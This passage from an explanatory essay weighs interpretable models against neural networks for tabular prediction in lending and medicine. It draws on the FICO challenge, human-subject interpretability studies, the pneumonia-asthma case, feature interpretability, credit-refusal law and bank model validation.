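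Another argument is that a post hoc explanation completely faithful to a model would be equal to it, leaving no need for the original, so any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. This argument is persuasive when the explanation is a simple model that imitates a complex one, such as Trepan's trees. It applies less to an explanation that answers a narrower question, such as whether a particular change would flip a decision, which one can check by running the model.

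Rudin's main example from lending is the FICO challenge of 2018, which asked teams to train a black box on home equity credit data and then explain it. Rudin and colleagues submitted a transparent model instead. They sorted the 23 columns into ten groups with names, such as delinquency, and built a small risk score for each group:

$$s_g = \sigma\Big(b_g + \sum_{j \in g} f_j(x_j)\Big), \qquad p = \sigma\Big(\beta_0 + \sum_{g=1}^{10} \beta_g\, s_g\Big)$$

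The functions $f_j$ are step functions, so a person can look up the points for each range of a column's values. The team found that the model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they tried, and FICO gave the entry a special recognition award.

This model's structure resembles that of an MLP with ten hidden units, but people chose the input columns for each unit and named the units before training. So a hidden layer can be made readable by limiting which columns each unit can combine.

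The entry supports Rudin's position on that table, as does later evidence. The home equity table in TabArena is almost certainly the same data, judging by its name and its 10,459 rows. The explainable boosting machine scored 0.799 on it, and the best model in the 2025 study scored 0.801. Sudjianto and colleagues' merged logistic regression had also matched their network on the FICO data. But the challenge is a weak test of the general claim, because a readable model can easily match the others when learned features add almost nothing.

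The wider evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Results on the other credit table, the diabetes table and the insurance costs all support Rudin's view, as does the finding that an ordinary MLP is barely ahead of an explainable boosting machine across all 51 datasets. Results on the protein and coupon tables count against a general rule, as do those on maternal health risk, where the stakes are high. Foundation models have also raised the standard a readable model has to meet. Kumo-Tabular's rating implies that it beats the explainable boosting machine on about 98 percent of TabArena's tables, although the margin may be tiny on some.

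TabArena doesn't fully test Rudin's claim, which assumes carefully prepared columns. Erickson and colleagues added no engineered features, which they note could improve accuracy and change the ranking. Such features would probably help simple models most, as the shortfall column did on the loan table. The leaderboard therefore measures what readable models achieve without an analyst who knows the subject. Such an analyst might lose less accuracy by choosing a readable model than the ratings suggest.

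## Experiments with people and cases from medicine and lending

Giving up some accuracy for a readable model is worthwhile only if people can use what they read, for example to predict the model's output, rely on it when they should, or catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested all three with volunteers, although few of the experiments used an MLP.

### Showing people the coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression that used either two columns (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the regression's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences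 between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-column model's coefficients ($350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot) were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who were given the eight-column model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, every version of the model helped, but people would have done even better by copying its predictions.

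The last apartment was invented. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, had the same result.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price themselves before they saw any model. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction:

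$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ is the prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The weights were about the same for the clear two-column model and the opaque eight-column one. This time, seeing the coefficients didn't make people worse at correcting the model's predictions for unusual apartments.

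The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of the 800 participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but this difference was no longer significant among those who had been warned.

The "black box" in these experiments was a linear regression with its coefficients hidden, so the experiments test the effect of showing people a formula and provide no evidence about hidden units. The participants were also laypeople with little at stake. The coefficients did help the researchers, who used them to see where the model would fail and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly.

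### Predicting the output of an MLP

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) used an MLP with two hidden layers of 50 units that predicted incomes in the Adult census data with 83.5 percent accuracy. Thirty-two students, each with at least one course in computer science or statistics, tried to predict the output of this network or of another that classified film reviews.

Students took two kinds of test. In the first, they studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and guessed its output on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations added, and guessed again. In the second, they saw a case with the model's prediction and guessed its output for an altered version, first without an explanation and then with one. The improvement between rounds measures what the explanation added. The model was right and wrong equally often on the test cases, so students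 gained nothing by guessing the true answer.

On the census data, students were right 70.7 percent of the time without explanations. LIME raised this by 11.25 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 20. Two other methods added about five points each, which could have been due to chance. Combining four kinds of explanation added only 0.3 points, although students rated the combination almost as highly as LIME. In general, ratings didn't predict whether a student would get the answer right, so asking people whether an explanation is good is a poor way to test it.

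This is direct evidence that a post hoc explanation can help people predict an MLP's output, but it is fragile. LIME on tabular data was the only one of ten combinations of method and data type with a significant effect, and its p-value of 0.014 would not be significant after a standard correction for ten comparisons. The study did not include a regression or additive model, so it can't show whether students would have found a readable model easier to predict.

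Such experiments are slow, and researchers have begun using language models in place of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanations. A high score might then reflect what the model could work out without them. A first round without explanations, like Hase and Bansal's, would help reveal this.

### Data scientists and a spike at age 38

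In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the Adult data and gave it to 11 data scientists at a technology company. Six used an explainable boosting machine and its curves, and five used an ensemble of boosted trees and SHAP plots. For one fault, the researchers replaced the ages of 10 percent of the high earners with the average, 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

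When the researchers asked about age and income, only four of the 11 participants expressed doubt. One, who had the readable model, was unsure why age 38 mattered so much but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

A larger survey of 197 data scientists then compared the two tools. Those who used the additive model read the plots more accurately and with less effort than those who used SHAP. However, the two groups had different models as well as different explanations, and neither model was an MLP.

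About half of the respondents saw plots with the column names rearranged so that the least important columns appeared to matter most. These respondents had less confidence in the model, but they were no more likely to voice a suspicion or to consider it unready for use. Few people in any group understood the plots. Only 5.6 percent could accurately describe the scores in the plots for single predictions, and only 1.9 percent could do so for the other plots.

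### The pneumonia project

In a well-known case from medicine, somebody did question an odd pattern. In the mid-1990s, a project at the University of Pittsburgh looked for pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods, including logistic regression, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour method. The project had records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, with 46 variables for each patient. It used 9,847 patients for training and the other 4,352 for testing. About 11 percent of the patients had died.

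*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one dataset, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the network's AUC was only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's.

The methods look closer in the 1997 paper. The researchers used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted the deaths among them. Whether they selected 10 percent of the patients or 60 percent, the models' error rates stayed within 1 percent of one another. Still, if a model selects 30 percent of the test patients, or about 1,300 people, a difference of one percentage point is 13 deaths. The regression may also have had an advantage, because the researchers who built it had included the test patients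 when they first screened its columns.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes another of the eight methods, which produced if-then rules. One program generated candidate rules, such as "low risk if younger than 23 with blood oxygen above 47.5". A second program chose among them. When it counted a death in the low-risk group as 30 times worse than an unnecessary admission, the chosen rules marked 1,521 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. This met the doctors' target death rate of about 1 percent.

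According to Caruana and colleagues, the rule learner also found, on one of the project's datasets, that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. But if a hospital used a model with this pattern to decide whom to send home, asthmatic patients would be denied the care that had lowered their risk.

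The 1995 paper contains no asthma rule, so the evidence for that rule comes from the later account. But Ambrosino and colleagues had identified the underlying weakness. Their data covered only hospital patients, so relying on any model trained on it means assuming that people who do well in hospital would do equally well at home.

The team could have repaired the network by removing the asthma column or retraining without the asthmatic patients. They rejected the network because it might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. For example, if pregnant women also received unusually intensive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could see the coefficient and change it.

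### What nobody tested in the network

None of these accounts reports a test of whether the network had learned the asthma pattern. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues reasoned that if the rule learner had found it, "certainly the neural nets had learned it, too". In the slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) wrote only that the network "probably did".

The inference is plausible. In *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery*, Tu, Weinstein and McNeil (1998) trained a neural network and a simple regression to predict deaths after heart surgery, and the two models' predictions had a correlation of 0.95. But two models can agree that well overall and still make different predictions for a small group, such as asthmatics.

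The team could have switched the asthma column from "no" to "yes" for each test patient and checked whether the network's prediction fell. The same test works for every other column, but it would miss patterns that appear only in combinations of columns, and a doctor would still have to judge which effects were wrong.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 curves and ten two-column terms on the same 14,199 patients. Its AUC was 0.858, versus 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model showed the asthma effect again, along with two similar effects that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients get care sooner. An expert can delete or redraw such a term without retraining the rest of the model.

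The comparison leaves out the neural network. If the network's lead over logistic regression really was 0.02, it would have scored about 0.863, slightly more than the additive model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says that the new additive models "appear to be as accurate as neural nets" on healthcare problems. That may be true, but the 2015 results don't test it.

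The case strongly supports training a readable model on the same data, because a readable model can expose a fault in the data that would affect any model. It is weaker evidence against the network, since nobody established what the network had learned or whether a repaired version would have been dangerous.

### Columns that people can't read

The additive model's curve for heart rate had an odd shape because of how the data were recorded. The recorded heart rate was 0 for 91 percent of patients, and no patient had a value between 40 and 120. Cooper and colleagues explain that the database used 0 for both normal and missing values. The curve shows exactly what the model does, but a doctor who took the values as actual heart rates would misread it.

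Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that a model is only as interpretable as its columns. In one of their projects, social workers who screened reports of child abuse received a risk score from a linear regression with more than 400 hand-made columns. The columns caused most of the confusion, more than the type of model or explanation did. One column was worded "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Another recorded that both parents' dates of birth were missing, and an expert couldn't imagine why this would lower a child's risk.

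Zytek and colleagues divide "interpretable" into separate properties. Here are five of them:

- **Readable:** the name uses familiar words, unlike "x12".
- **Understandable:** the column measures something people reason about, such as age, but not the logarithm of humidity.
- **Meaningful:** users have reason to believe that it is related to the outcome.
- **Trackable:** people can trace the value back to the raw data.
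- **Simulatable:** people know enough to recompute the value. "Test grade over time" fails, because it could be a slope or a difference.

The loan table's shortfall column has all five properties. If the analyst standardized the column and took its logarithm, it might predict slightly better, but a loan officer could no longer reason about it. A hidden unit in a network's first layer is trackable and simulatable, because anyone with the weights can recompute its value from the input columns, but it is usually neither readable nor understandable.

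The researchers drew these conclusions mostly from their experience in five fields and ran no controlled comparisons of different columns. Few other studies offer such comparisons. Of the 106 papers on interpretable features that the researchers reviewed, only 30 offered a definition or measure, and only one directly measured interpretability with users. Seven defined interpretable features as those that people select or build, or features similar to those, which would make most engineered features interpretable by definition.

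One remedy is to convert columns back before showing them to anyone, for example by replacing "gender is female: TRUE" with "gender: female". Another is to group numbers into meaningful ranges, such as infant, toddler and teenager. The model can lose some accuracy if it uses the ranges itself. On the pneumonia data, the additive model's AUC fell by about 0.01 when it used ranges chosen by doctors.

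### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. These must describe factors that the lender actually considered, so the lender has to translate the columns in its data into reasons. The reasons can reveal discrimination or an error in the applicant's records and show the applicant what to improve.

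European Union data protection law gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that handing over a complex formula doesn't satisfy this right. It suggested that a company could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems like these were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

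A scorecard awards points for each column and adds them up, so the reasons for a rejection are easy to find. Suppose a rejected applicant gets 20 points for the size of the repayment and 30 for the length of their credit history, while approved applicants average 55 and 40. The applicant lost 35 points on the repayment and 10 on credit history, so the repayment is the main reason. In a logistic regression, a column's Shapley value, measured against the average of a comparison group, plays the same role as the points lost.

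In an MLP no column has points of its own, so the lender needs an attribution method. Suppose the lender refuses a borrower from group D, with a repayment of 5 and spare income of 3, and calculates Shapley values against each of the approved groups in turn. The results, in log-odds of default, are:

| Comparison group | Regression: repayment | Regression: spare income | Shortfall network: repayment | Shortfall network: spare income |
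|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (3, 3) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| B (3, 5) | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| C (5, 5) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

In both models, the main reason depends on the comparison group, so a lender should fix the group in advance. The models differ in what the attributions mean for the applicant. With group B as the comparison, cutting the repayment to 3 would lower the log-odds by 3 in either model. This equals the amount attributed to the repayment in the regression, but it is twice the amount attributed to it in the network, where the cut removes the whole shortfall. Raising the spare income to 5 would also remove the shortfall and lower the network's log-odds by 3. A notice that gave both the repayment and the spare income as reasons could leave the applicant believing that both had to change.

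A lender can avoid this by running the network on altered applications and reporting a change that would have led to approval, which is close to what the EU court suggested. With a scorecard built on the shortfall column, the lender doesn't need to search for such a change, because the reason for a refusal is that the repayment exceeds the applicant's spare income.

### How banks check a model

Banks also have to satisfy their own validators, who review models independently of the people who built them. *Model Validation Practice in Banking* (Sudjianto and Zhang, 2024) describes how US banks applied guidance that regulators issued in 2011. Validators assess whether a model's design makes sense, test its results, and monitor it in use. They examine riskier models more closely.

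Sudjianto and Zhang prefer columns that a person can connect to the outcome, such as the ratio of debt to income. They also recommend keeping interactions simple and choosing columns whose effect always runs in one direction. They believe good columns reduce the need for a complex model, but offer this as professional advice and don't test it. They don't rule out learned features, and their guide lists MLPs among the ways to transform raw data. Its example is a network that combines credit history and transaction behaviour to classify credit risk.

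A validator may want to confirm that a higher income never raises the predicted risk. In a logistic regression, this means checking the sign of one coefficient. In a ReLU network, the validator can unwrap the local linear models and check the income coefficient in each. A computer can do this quickly, even for the 7,423 local models of the FICO network. But these models cover only the regions that contain training rows. As an applicant's income rises, the application may cross into regions that nobody has checked, and the predicted risk could rise there.
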